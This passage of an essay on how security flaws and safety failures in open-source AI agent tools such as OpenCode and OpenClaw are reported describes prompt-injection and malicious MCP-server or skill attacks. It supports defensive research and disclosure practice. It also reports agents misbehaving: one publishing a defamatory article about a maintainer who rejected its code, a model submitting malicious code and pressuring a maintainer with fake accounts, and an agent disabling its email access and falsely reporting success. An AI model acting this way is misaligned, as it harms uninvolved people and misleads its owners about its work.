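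Anomaly's published explanation is short, but one can make a stronger case for its position. An MCP server supplies text to a model that can run commands, so a malicious server could try prompt injection even if the sign-in process had no bugs. If OpenCode can't protect its users from a server they have chosen, a CVE for one attack route might make them think the other routes were safe. Anyscale had a similar worry about adding authentication to Ray.

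One of OpenCode's harshest critics, wren.wtf, draws a similar line in *Stop Using OpenCode*, which treats none of the faults it lists as a security disclosure. *Stop Using OpenCode* argues that the tool basically passes a model's output to a command line, so nobody should be surprised when this goes wrong. Anthropic, like Anomaly, leaves the choice of server to users. In the documentation for its own coding agent, Claude Code, it encourages them to write their own MCP servers or use ones from providers they trust.

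#### Why the flaw still looks like a vulnerability

Adding a remote server means trusting it to answer requests, which takes much less trust than letting it run programs on your computer. A malicious server could try to run programs through prompt injection, but this may fail because the model ignores the injection or the user refuses a permission request. Pillar's attack did not depend on the model and needed no further consent once the sign-in had begun, so it gave the server an ability it did not reliably have before.

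The error was also in OpenCode's own software. OpenCode opened the browser with a widely used package called open. Somebody reported the danger in that package in 2023, and version 11 fixed it, but OpenCode was still using an older version. Anomaly's policy excludes what an MCP server does, which is not quite the same as excluding what OpenCode does with the server's reply. curl's team checks every byte that comes back from a server, even though curl's users also choose which servers to contact.

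In other cases, Anomaly does treat attacks by outsiders as vulnerabilities. In September, *Discovering and exploiting a remote code execution vulnerability in OpenCode (GHSA-632h-h47v-g4x4)* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2026) described a flaw that a malicious web page could use to run code on a developer's machine, and this flaw has an advisory. Anomaly can distinguish the two cases because a developer who visits a page has not added it to OpenCode's settings. But few users would expect signing in to a service to be more dangerous than visiting a stranger's website.

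Another project, mcp-remote, had almost the same flaw in 2025, and that one did receive a CVE (CVE-2025-6514). mcp-remote connects programs to remote MCP servers. It too received a web address from the server during sign-in and let part of it reach the command line. In the CVE record, the server is the attacker. GitLab's *mcp-remote exposed to OS command injection via untrusted MCP server connections* describes the danger as coming from "untrusted MCP servers", which Anomaly excludes.

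The comparison doesn't prove that Anomaly broke a rule, because CNAs use their own judgement and mcp-remote exists to connect to remote servers, which gives its users a better reason to expect protection from them. But the flaws put users in much the same danger, and only mcp-remote's users could get an automatic warning. A company with both tools installed would have received an alert only for mcp-remote and might have assumed that the other tool was safe.

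OpenCode's flaw deserved a CVE under the broken-promise test, because signing in to a service carries an obvious unwritten promise that the service will not run programs on your computer. Pillar's proposed score of 9.8 seems slightly too high, because the developer has to start the sign-in, and counting that step would lower the score to 8.8.

It also matters that Anomaly is a company. A volunteer might exclude a category of flaws because they have no time to deal with them, but Anomaly had already spent time fixing this one, and describing it would have taken very little more. Anomaly could have told users that the update closed a security hole while maintaining that the flaw did not meet its definition of a vulnerability.

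### How OpenClaw redrew its line

OpenClaw's maintainers had a better reason to keep reports out, which was that researchers were sending more than the team could handle. This began soon after the project took its present name on 29 January 2026 and passed 200,000 stars within weeks. Most of the maintainers have day jobs, though the project also has a foundation with some staff and gets help from several companies.

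In *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, OpenClaw's creator says that GitHub recorded 1,309 advisories between 10 January and 30 April, or about 12 a day. The team published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. The most alarming reports were the least reliable:

| Severity in the report | Reports | Published | Closed as invalid | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 109 | 14 | 95 | 87% |
| Anything else | 1,200 | 521 | 651 | 54% |

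Some reporters argued that an agent able to run commands must have a remote-code-execution flaw. Others reported the inherent risks of a dangerous optional mode as vulnerabilities. The project itself judged these reports, and an outsider might have disagreed with some of its decisions. Still, the team published 535 advisories in under four months, which suggests that it was not simply refusing to admit mistakes.

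The creator writes that the team needed "a triage tool, not a magical sandbox". The team used the security policy as that tool, and the policy became more precise as reports came in.

The 8 February version of OpenClaw's *Security Policy* (2026) asked people reporting a problem to include the steps to reproduce it, its impact and, if possible, a small demonstration. A copy of the policy from version 2026.2.22 lists "Prompt injection attacks" among its exclusions, without qualification. Taken literally, this would exclude any flaw that an attacker reaches through the model, even if the attack also defeats a separate safeguard. OpenClaw also excluded deployments exposed to the public internet and setups where people who don't trust each other share one installation.

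A later copy of OpenClaw's policy excludes prompt injection only when there is no "boundary bypass". Reporters have to show which of the project's documented boundaries the attack crosses and explain why none of the exclusions applies. The official documentation now names the boundaries more clearly, excluding attacks that rely on prompt injection alone, "without a policy, auth, or sandbox bypass". Under these rules, it is not a vulnerability if a malicious email gets the model to send a message its owner allowed it to send, but it is one if the email gets the model out of its sandbox.

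The OpenClaw team applied the rule in another advisory, treating a flaw as a vulnerability even though the attack could start with a prompt injection. OpenClaw's agents can use a tool to change the program's settings, and the developers meant to stop the model from changing the most sensitive ones. They kept a list of forbidden settings by hand, but the program gained new settings faster than they updated the list. According to OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, a model under an attacker's influence could make lasting changes to how the program ran commands or forwarded passwords.

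The new wording is better than the old one because maintainers can fix a broken guard and users can install the fix, but nobody has a patch that stops malicious emails from ever misleading a model. The change may have made less difference in practice than the wording suggests, though. By the end of February the project already had five advisories about the text its models read, including one about Slack channel information that OpenClaw added to the model's instructions.

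#### What the advisories were about

Suwansathit and colleagues sorted OpenClaw's advisories by the part of the system they affected. They began with 190 advisories in February 2026 and had collected 470 by mid-April.

| Where the flaw was | February | April | Share in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway, which passes messages between the other parts | 40 | 121 | 25.7% |
| Connections to chat services | 35 | 119 | 25.3% |
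| Rules about which commands may run | 46 | 77 | 16.4% |
| Link between the model's decisions and its tools | 40 | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container that isolates the agent | 17 | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 7 | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text the model reads | 5 | 11 | 2.3% |
| Other | 0 | 6 | 1.3% |

Most of these flaws can be understood without any experience of language models. For example, OpenClaw checked a command's text to see whether it was forbidden, but people can write the same command in many ways. The researchers' main criticism is that OpenClaw handled trust separately in each of its parts. The developers of the chat connections repeatedly made the same mistake about names because they had no shared code for checking a sender's identity.

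Prompt injection may cause more of the danger than its 2.3% share of the collection suggests. Researchers had filed far more than 470 reports by April, so the 470 in the collection are probably the advisories OpenClaw had published. The project normally rejects reports of prompt injection alone, so these would rarely appear in the count, however often the attacks worked. The table is good evidence that an agent tool can have hundreds of ordinary security flaws, but it can't show which failures hurt users most.

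Such a count can miss attacks made through a malicious plugin. OpenClaw's users can install "skills", folders of instructions that the program adds to the text its model reads. One skill was advertised as providing stock prices, but its instructions were for the model to have the user install another program first, which was malware. The attacker did not have to bypass OpenClaw's rules about commands, because the user ran the installer by hand on the agent's advice. OpenClaw treats a skill as though the user who installed it had written it, much as Anomaly trusts the MCP servers that its users add.

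By the summer, the security firm Trail of Bits had also audited OpenClaw. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the project's own announcement, reports that the firm confirmed 24 vulnerabilities. Two were high severity, 16 medium and six low, with none critical. The auditors used AI to search for flaws, and experts reviewed the results. The audit was part of OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, as was Calif's audit of PHP. OpenClaw has fixed everything that needed fixing.

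The auditors' findings again concerned permissions more than the model's judgement. OpenClaw sometimes lost track of a request's permissions when the agent needed several steps to carry it out. It could also check one resource and then use another, or let a long-running task continue after its owner had withdrawn access. Such tasks are common in agent tools, so developers can't assume that a permission checked at the start will remain valid throughout the task.

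#### A dispute over settings

OpenClaw's maintainers also object when researchers test their software in a way they advise against. In *Agents of Chaos*, published in February, twenty researchers spent two weeks attacking six OpenClaw agents and found serious failures. OpenClaw's creator complains that the researchers gave the agents full administrative power, disabled safeguards and used no sandbox, then presented the results as what ordinary users would experience. The researchers have since added a note saying they had turned safeguards off.

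The complaint is fair about the disabled safeguards but weaker about the sandbox, because under OpenClaw's own policy the sandbox is off unless the user turns it on. Many ordinary users would not have had one either. Researchers should say which settings they changed, but if they leave a dangerous default alone, they are testing what a new user gets.

### The same argument about a protocol

A similar dispute has arisen over MCP itself. A program that uses a local MCP server starts it as another program on the same machine, usually with the same access. The command that starts the server is normally a setting, so anyone who can change that setting can run any program.

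Researchers have reported attacks that use this design, but the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) consider it intended behaviour. According to its security page, the project accepts reports of flaws in the standard or its official code libraries, such as ways to bypass a login or steal an access token. It does not count attacks between a program and its local server as vulnerabilities. The libraries do not try to protect one from the other because both may have the same access to the machine.

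This is sound on its own terms, because a protocol can't provide isolation that the operating system doesn't enforce. Curl trusts its command line for the same reason.

Penligent, a security company, argues in a blog post that starting local programs, as developer tools have done for decades, is not inherently wrong but becomes dangerous when a product lets a web request, a model or an online marketplace determine which program to start. The protocol's maintainers can therefore be right about their design even when a product built on it has a serious vulnerability.

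This resembles the argument over node-ip, whose author didn't think his library was at fault when callers used it carelessly. Giving each product's mistake its own CVE record helps users, because they can update that product. But every developer then has to discover the same danger, whereas a safer official library might protect many of them at once. MCP's maintainers could warn developers prominently or make them confirm that a command comes from a trusted source, even if they never accept that the current design is a vulnerability.

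Adversa AI's *TrustFall* concerns coding agents that open a project somebody else wrote. The project's files can include settings for the agent, which in Claude Code can define MCP servers. Claude Code asks whether the user trusts the folder. Once the user agreed, a malicious project could run code on their machine. Adversa AI confirmed the same behaviour in coding agents from Google, Cursor and GitHub.

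Anthropic rejected the report because, in its threat model, accepting "Yes, I trust this folder" means accepting all the project's settings. Adversa AI complained of an "informed consent gap", saying the question did not make clear how much the user was agreeing to, but it did not dispute where Anthropic had drawn the boundary. It also demonstrated a version that required no click, in an automated system that builds and tests code. No user is present to read the question in such a system, so it is hard to say that a user consented.

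### When the limit is fair

Every project needs to exclude some problems from what it counts as a vulnerability, or maintainers could never close a report. An exclusion is easiest to defend when the attacker already has the power they would gain. For example, OpenClaw rejects reports that depend on changing the program's own settings files. Anyone who can edit those files can already tell the agent what to do, so a CVE would warn users about an attacker who has effectively taken over.

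MCP's rule for local servers also passes this test. Anomaly's rule passes it for local servers, but less clearly for remote ones. The server in Pillar's report was on another machine and, without the reported behaviour, had no direct way to run programs on the developer's machine. Anomaly can answer that prompt injection already gave the server an indirect way, but that depends on the model following the injected instructions, so it is a poor reason to leave a reliable route open. Anomaly shipped the fix, so it evidently agreed that the direct route was worth closing.

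Consent is harder to judge, because people often agree to things they don't understand. Telling users to add only servers they trust is useful advice, but users might reasonably think it means trusting the server with their data. If the developers mean "trust it to run anything on your machine", they should say so next to the button that adds a server, not only in a security policy that most users never open. Even a careful user can't agree in advance to trust an unknown new owner if the server later changes hands.

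The limit should also fit the way the developers encourage people to use the product. OpenClaw's developers assume in their documentation that each installation has one trusted owner. They tell people who don't trust each other to use separate installations with separate passwords, and preferably separate machines. This rule is clear, and a careful group can follow it. But OpenClaw also works in group chats, and version 2.0 introduced shared sessions in which several people use the same agent. Colleagues may trust each other enough for that, but the more the developers promote shared use, the less they can dismiss its dangers as user error.

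Prompt injection is the hardest case because maintainers can reasonably exclude it from what counts as a vulnerability, yet doing so leaves users badly exposed. Maintainers can't fix it with an update, and a CVE is a poor way to describe a weakness that affects every version. If they accepted every successful injection as a new vulnerability, they could publish a separate CVE for each email that manipulated the agent.

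Users can't avoid the risk by following the rules, though, because a personal assistant that reads email has to read messages from strangers. Its owner can use a sandbox, limit which tools the agent may use and require approval before it sends anything, but each of these makes the agent less useful. OpenClaw's current exclusion is fair as a rule for sorting reports, provided its maintainers don't present it as evidence that users are safe. It is fairer than the February version because it leaves the maintainers responsible for the safeguards they do provide.

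A project's money and staff affect what users can reasonably demand of it, but not whether a flaw is a vulnerability. An unpaid maintainer may have to exclude whole categories of attack from the project's security policy and ask users to isolate the software themselves. Anomaly can adopt the same policy, but it has less excuse for not disclosing a flaw it has already fixed.

Some of the people at risk have never used the software. An agent with access to a user's inbox can read messages from the user's friends, patients or customers, and may send those messages to the company that runs the model. Even if the user accepted the developers' threat model, they could not accept it on behalf of these people, who did not choose the agent or its MCP servers.

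## How safety failures of open-source agent tools should be published

If a malicious email causes an agent to send a file it had permission to send, the person who finds the failure will probably not get a CVE. The same is true if an agent deletes the wrong folder. Users still need to hear about such failures, and since 2024 researchers have proposed several ways to report them. They usually call these failures AI flaws, a broader term than "vulnerability" that also covers harm without an attacker.

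### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour that falls outside a model's intent and scope. The intent is what the developers say the model is for, and the scope is what they say it can and can't handle. The paper proposes that both appear in a model card, a document that describes the model to its users. If people commonly used the model in a way nobody had foreseen, the scope could expand to cover that use. An independent panel would settle disputes.

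Reporting a model's mistakes is harder than reporting a software bug, because everyone expects some mistakes. A spam filter will always miss a few messages, so a report of one missed email is of little use, but a simple method for getting past the filter is worth reporting. Cattell and colleagues therefore want statistical evidence for most flaws, but not for failures that a developer would consider unacceptable even once.

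*Building Trust* (2024) proposes a catalogue modelled on CVE. The reporter and the model's provider would examine a problem together, and if it turned out to be a safety hazard, a neutral body would give it a "Common Flaws and Exposures" number.

The broadest proposal comes from Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper with 34 authors from security, law, machine learning and other fields. They want three things:

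- **A standard flaw report, with rules of good faith for researchers.** According to a summary by Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, the report would name the system, explain how to reproduce the flaw and say which policy it violates. If the flaw is in a model's output, the report should also say how often it appears.
- **Disclosure programmes that cover more than security, with legal protection.** A provider's terms of service may forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection. Under a "safe harbour", the provider would promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules.
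- **A coordination centre.** It would pass each report to everyone who could help fix the flaw, and decide how long to wait before telling the public.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems before building their own form. The systems were run by AI companies, security agencies and AI incident databases, and their forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Someone who found a flaw in several models often had to fill in a separate form for each company, because companies rarely shared reports with competitors.

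The researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Reporters wanted a short form, while the people who receive reports wanted more detail. FLARE-AI has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and the answers to three opening questions determine which fields appear. The first question is whether the flaw has already caused harm, and the second is whether someone with bad intent could use it. The third identifies reports involving child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to submit as evidence, and the form directs those reporters to the proper authorities.

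A reporter can then download the finished report or send it to any of dozens of companies, agencies and databases at once. CERT/CC, MITRE, Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop FLARE-AI, and several organisations have agreed to connect to it. The researchers have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

The definitions in these proposals would treat prompt injection differently. Under Cattell and colleagues' definition, a developer could argue that prompt injection doesn't count because it is a known limitation, and so is neither unexpected nor outside the stated scope. FLARE-AI's definition covers anything that allows someone to violate "an explicit or implicit policy" on safety or security, even if the developers expected it. FLARE-AI's definition suits agent tools better, because users need to hear about a danger even if the developers have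 long known about it. But it has the same weakness as the CVE definition, since people will disagree about what the implicit policy is.

### What the proposals expect from the recipient

A company that runs a chatbot usually controls the model, the software around it and most of the settings. With an open-source agent tool, one organisation may develop the model, volunteers may maintain the tool, strangers may write its plugins, and the person running it chooses the settings. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) criticises testers for concentrating on models and neglecting the systems built around them. A report about an agent tool has to cover both the model and the system around it.

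Some of the proposals would work for a volunteer project, but others assume that a company will receive the report:

| Proposal | What it requires | Fit with a volunteer project |
|---|---|---|
| Standard flaw report | Somebody to read it | Good |
| Statement of intent and scope | Some writing | Good, because a security policy already does part of this |
| Legal safe harbour | A company that might otherwise sue | Mostly unnecessary for the code, but useful for a hosted model |
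| Flaw bounty | Money and staff for triage | Poor |
| Dispute panel | An outside body to run it | Possible if somebody else pays |
| Routing to many recipients | Somebody to triage each copy | Good for reaching outside bodies, risky for maintainers |

Researchers need legal protection more for testing the model behind a tool than for testing the tool itself. A researcher testing OpenClaw with a hosted model such as Claude has to follow the model provider's terms, which OpenClaw's maintainers can't waive.

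Routing reports to several recipients could add to volunteers' workload. FLARE-AI saves reporters from filling in the same form repeatedly, but everyone who receives a copy still has to check it. curl's experience suggests that maintainers get more reports when reports become easier to send. Longpre and colleagues warn that small developers may find it harder than large ones to connect to FLARE-AI, but they do not discuss this extra workload. Their seven groups of experts included AI companies, academics and bug-bounty platforms, but no group of volunteer maintainers.

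FLARE-AI would help volunteers most if it sent reports first to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which could merge duplicates and pass on only what the maintainers can fix. Eight of the 12 reporting systems in the survey already accept reports about any AI system, so people can report a flaw even when no company is behind the tool.

### Publish at once, or warn the developers first?

The case for publishing at once is strongest when the weakness is part of the design. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes failures that better engineering would probably fix from fundamental ones that may require a different kind of system, and it classes prompt injection as fundamental. An embargo on a fundamental weakness would protect nobody, because there is no patch to wait for, and it would delay users who could otherwise limit the agent's access immediately.

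The July 2026 post *Stop Using OpenCode*, which wren.wtf does not consider a security disclosure, follows similar reasoning. Some of its complaints clearly belong in public. For example, when the agent tries to open a file outside the project, OpenCode lets the user answer "yes", "no" or "always", but not "never". If the request comes from a subagent, a helper that the main agent starts for part of a task, answering "no" stops the helper and loses its unfinished work. Users therefore get into the habit of saying yes and may eventually approve something dangerous. Publishing this complaint gives attackers little useful information, and users who read it can move the agent into a container the same day.

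The post also describes ways to run code on a user's machine, and the argument is weaker for those. OpenCode's developers could fix such errors one by one, and attackers could use them in the meantime, even if the post says it is not a security disclosure.

One reason to warn the developers first is that even a few details can help copycats work faster, as the accidental PHP video did. Agent tools may be even more exposed, because many of them use the same few models. Longpre and Appel point out that similar systems often share flaws, which makes it riskier to publish a flaw before anyone has fixed it.

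Telling developers privately before publication also helps catch mistakes. One of OpenCode's developers replied to the post that the program no longer deleted old tool results from the model's memory, one of the behaviours it criticised. Both could be right, because wren.wtf had specified the exact version of the code. If the developers had seen a draft, they could have pointed out the change before readers drew the wrong conclusion about the current version.

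Telling maintainers before publication is also fairer to volunteers, who would otherwise learn of a problem at the same time as angry users, but the report has to reach them. After a researcher reported that OpenCode let outsiders run code, one of its developers, posting as thdxr, said in January 2026 that the report had gone to an unmonitored address taken from a different repository. He accepted that the project was at fault for not having a proper security policy in its main repository.

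These arguments apply to different parts of a finding, so a researcher can often publish it in stages. The researcher can publish the general weakness and any advice for users immediately. A working attack on a safeguard that the developers can repair should wait for the repair or an agreed date.

### A failure with nobody to notify

Sometimes the person who finds a safety failure can't warn anyone privately. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a small performance improvement to the project. Shambaugh rejected it because matplotlib required any new code to involve a human who understood the changes. The agent then published an article accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. It had searched the web for personal information about him, and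 some details in the article were false.

*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, by the maintainer Shambaugh, explains why he couldn't just ask a company to stop the agent. OpenClaw runs on people's own computers, with models from various providers, and nobody needs to register an agent. So he published what had happened and asked the owner to get in touch.

The agent's owner came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The agent ran on several companies' models, so no single company could see everything it did. The owner had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and often answered its questions with messages like "you respond, dont ask me". After the agent reported complaints about the article, the owner told it to be more professional but left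 it running for six days. Shambaugh asked the owner to shut it down, and it stopped being active on GitHub.

This is good evidence for publishing quickly when a harmful agent is still running and its owner is unknown. There was no one useful to send a private report to, but the public account seems to have reached the one person who could turn the agent off.

Publishing quickly also caused problems. The technology news site Ars Technica covered the story with quotations that Shambaugh had never written, and later admitted that AI had made them up. Shambaugh said that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where people had linked directly to its article. Some readers didn't know that the task was a training exercise for new contributors. Shambaugh had spent longer writing up the task than he would have spent fixing the code.

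It is also unclear what kind of failure this was. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that its owner directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. He bases these estimates on evidence such as the agent's 59 hours of continuous activity and the difference between its writing style and its owner's. If the agent acted alone, there was no human attacker. Otherwise, a person used a tool to harass somebody, and changing the tool might not have stopped them.

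He also published the file that defined the agent's personality. It had an instruction not to back down and described the agent as a "scientific programming God", but contained no instruction to attack anyone and none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. Publishing the file is useful to other owners, who might write something similar. He withheld clues to the owner's identity because he didn't want to start a witch hunt, and asked GitHub to preserve the agent's account as a public record. Other researchers could do the same to keep the evidence available while protecting people who could become targets.

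### Maintainers who never agreed to take part

MJ Rathbun's owner was experimenting on the people who had to review its code. Two researchers at the University of Minnesota had done the same in 2020, when they used false names to send patches to the Linux kernel's developers. The patches appeared to fix small bugs but would have introduced vulnerabilities, and the researchers wanted to see whether reviewers would notice. They planned to reveal the problem before anyone added the code. The university's ethics board decided that this was not research on human subjects.

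In April 2021 a student from the same group sent more faulty patches and said they came from a new bug-finding tool. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, suspected another experiment and banned contributions from the university. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper. Kernel developers then checked more than 400 earlier contributions from the university and found that most were fine.

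The researchers asked an important question, as the xz backdoor showed three years later. But the ethics board's decision was hard to defend, because the experiment tested how people reviewed code, and took up their time, without their permission.

With agent tools, such experiments can happen even when nobody intends them. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published an account of a July test in which an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

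Human approval doesn't solve this problem. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) point out in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that asking the user to approve each action can prevent accidents, but a malicious user can approve an attack on somebody who has not consented. A careless researcher can likewise approve sending an agent's code to a maintainer who has not agreed to receive it.

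The experiment in *Agents of Chaos* was better contained. Shapira and colleagues ran their agents on isolated machines, used a private chat server and recruited twenty researchers to test them. Even so, one agent published some of the researchers' names without permission.

### Seven candidate norms

Current practice and the proposals suggest seven norms for publishing failures of agent tools. Some are already routine for ordinary vulnerabilities, and others are inferences from the cases above.

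| Norm | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the failure and count how often it happens | Software security, Cattell and colleagues, Longpre and Appel | Reproducing is established, counting is a proposal |
| Name the boundary it crosses | OpenClaw's security policy | Established for some projects' vulnerabilities, an inference for other failures |
| Separate the model, the tool and the settings | Majumdar and colleagues, FLARE-AI | Inference |
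| Set a date | Coordinated disclosure | Established for vulnerabilities, an inference for design weaknesses |
| Offer a fix or a workaround | FFmpeg's developers, GitHub and Microsoft's pilot | Common request, not yet standard |
| Publish an advisory even if the fix went out quietly | CVE Program rules | Established for vulnerabilities, an inference for changes in a model's behaviour |
| Get consent from people the test will affect | Research ethics | Established for research, an inference for people who run agents |

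Counting failures is useful because agents do not behave the same way every time. Shapira and colleagues object that one realistic example is often enough to show that a system is vulnerable, and they are right that it proves the failure can happen. But a maintainer who can't reproduce it may close the report as false. If a failure happens with probability *p* in each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of not seeing it in *n* attempts is:

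Chance of missing the failure = (1 − *p*)^*n*

| How often the failure happens | Chance of missing it in 10 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

The same calculation applies when a maintainer tests a fix. If a failure used to happen once in twenty attempts, ten clean attempts are weak evidence that it has been fixed. Hundreds of attempts can be expensive, and some events, such as MJ Rathbun's article, can't be repeated. A finder who has seen a failure only once should still report it, but should state that it happened once and provide the logs. Shapira and colleagues published the full record of their agents' chat conversations.

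Asking finders to name a boundary is risky because developers can draw their boundaries to exclude whatever they don't want to fix. OpenCode's policy, for instance, excludes anything that the company running the model does with users' data. The finder can respond by naming an obvious unwritten boundary and saying that it is unwritten. When a failure involves no attacker, the finder can instead say what a reasonable user would have expected the agent to do.

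A report should also state what the model did, what the tool allowed and which settings the researcher changed. AI companies told FLARE-AI's developers that they need to know the exact model and version, and how the user accessed it, because the same model may behave differently in another product. Even if a failure comes from a combination of these factors, a researcher can test them by changing one at a time. If the failure also happens with a different model, the tool's maintainers probably have something to fix. If it disappears when the researcher restores a default safeguard, the finding mainly concerns people who turn that safeguard off.

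The tool's version can also change during the research. Shapira and colleagues upgraded OpenClaw partway through their study, on 10 February, after problems with scheduled tasks. They used Kimi K2.5 for four agents and Claude Opus 4.6 for two, but the study was exploratory and does not show which model is safer.

A deadline can't oblige a volunteer to write a fix, so researchers should use it only to let maintainers know when users will hear about the problem. For a design weakness, a few days is usually enough for maintainers to correct factual errors in the report. They shouldn't be able to postpone publication indefinitely by promising a redesign.

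A finder may not know the code well enough to write a good patch, and a poor one creates more work for reviewers. In that case, a tested workaround, such as a setting that stops the agent from sending messages without approval, is more useful. For prompt injection, a workaround may be all that anyone can offer. The finder should also say which functions the user loses by applying it, because people will soon undo a change that makes the agent useless.

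Developers may object that an advisory draws attackers to a fix they had kept quiet. This is a good reason to wait until users can install the release, but a poor one afterwards, because attackers can already study the new code. If the developers still refuse to publish an advisory, as Anomaly did with OpenCode, the finder can publish it. When developers change a default or the model's instructions to prevent a harmful action, a line in the release notes would usually be enough.

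Maintainers of a volunteer project could agree to receive test patches at some point in the next six months, without knowing which ones. This would address the usual objection to asking for consent, that people behave differently when they know about a test. Companies do something similar when a manager approves a test without telling the rest of the staff. If the maintainers refuse, researchers can use a copy of the project and recruit their own reviewers. The results might be less realistic, but maintainers have no obligation to make an experiment realistic. People who run agents should likewise check a project's policy on AI contributions before sending code, and stay available to answer for what they send.

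### Applying them to two failures

The norms are easy to apply to OpenCode's old local server, which started without a password. A researcher can test it on their own computer, so nobody else has to consent. The attack does not depend on a model's choices, so one working demonstration is enough. The boundary is also obvious, because only the user should be able to give the computer commands.

The difficult part was reaching the developers. A finder who gets no answer shouldn't assume the project has refused to act. They can try another channel, or post a public request for a security contact without describing the flaw. The publication date should leave the developers time to respond after someone receives the report. After the fix, a CVE record can warn users automatically, as it did in this case.

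A failure from *Agents of Chaos* is harder to handle. One of the agents, Ash, was supposed to delete an email containing a secret but had no tool for deleting messages. It disabled its email client instead and reported that the secret was gone, although the data was still recoverable. A researcher had set up the situation, but an ordinary user could innocently ask an agent to delete a message.

To reproduce this, the researcher would have to start each attempt from an identical copy of the machine, because OpenClaw agents can rewrite their own memory and instructions. They would record how often the agent damaged its email access and how often it falsely reported success, since these are separate failures. They would also have to state that the agents had unrestricted access to the command line. Repeating the test with another model would help show how much of the problem came from Kimi K2.5,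 the model behind Ash.

The tool lacks a delete command, which developers can add. They could also make the agent ask its owner before it resets an account, and have ordinary software check whether the message is gone. The false report is harder to fix, because the model may make the same mistake with a different task. A CVE record would be a poor fit because no attacker crossed a security boundary, but the agent broke two reasonable expectations, that it would not destroy its owner's access to email just to delete one message and that it would report the result truthfully.

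The researcher could publish the whole finding after removing the secret and giving the maintainers a few days to correct mistakes. FLARE-AI would accept it and could send it to the model's developer and an incident database. An ordinary public bug report about the missing command, with the test attached, would help OpenClaw's maintainers more than another message in their security inbox.
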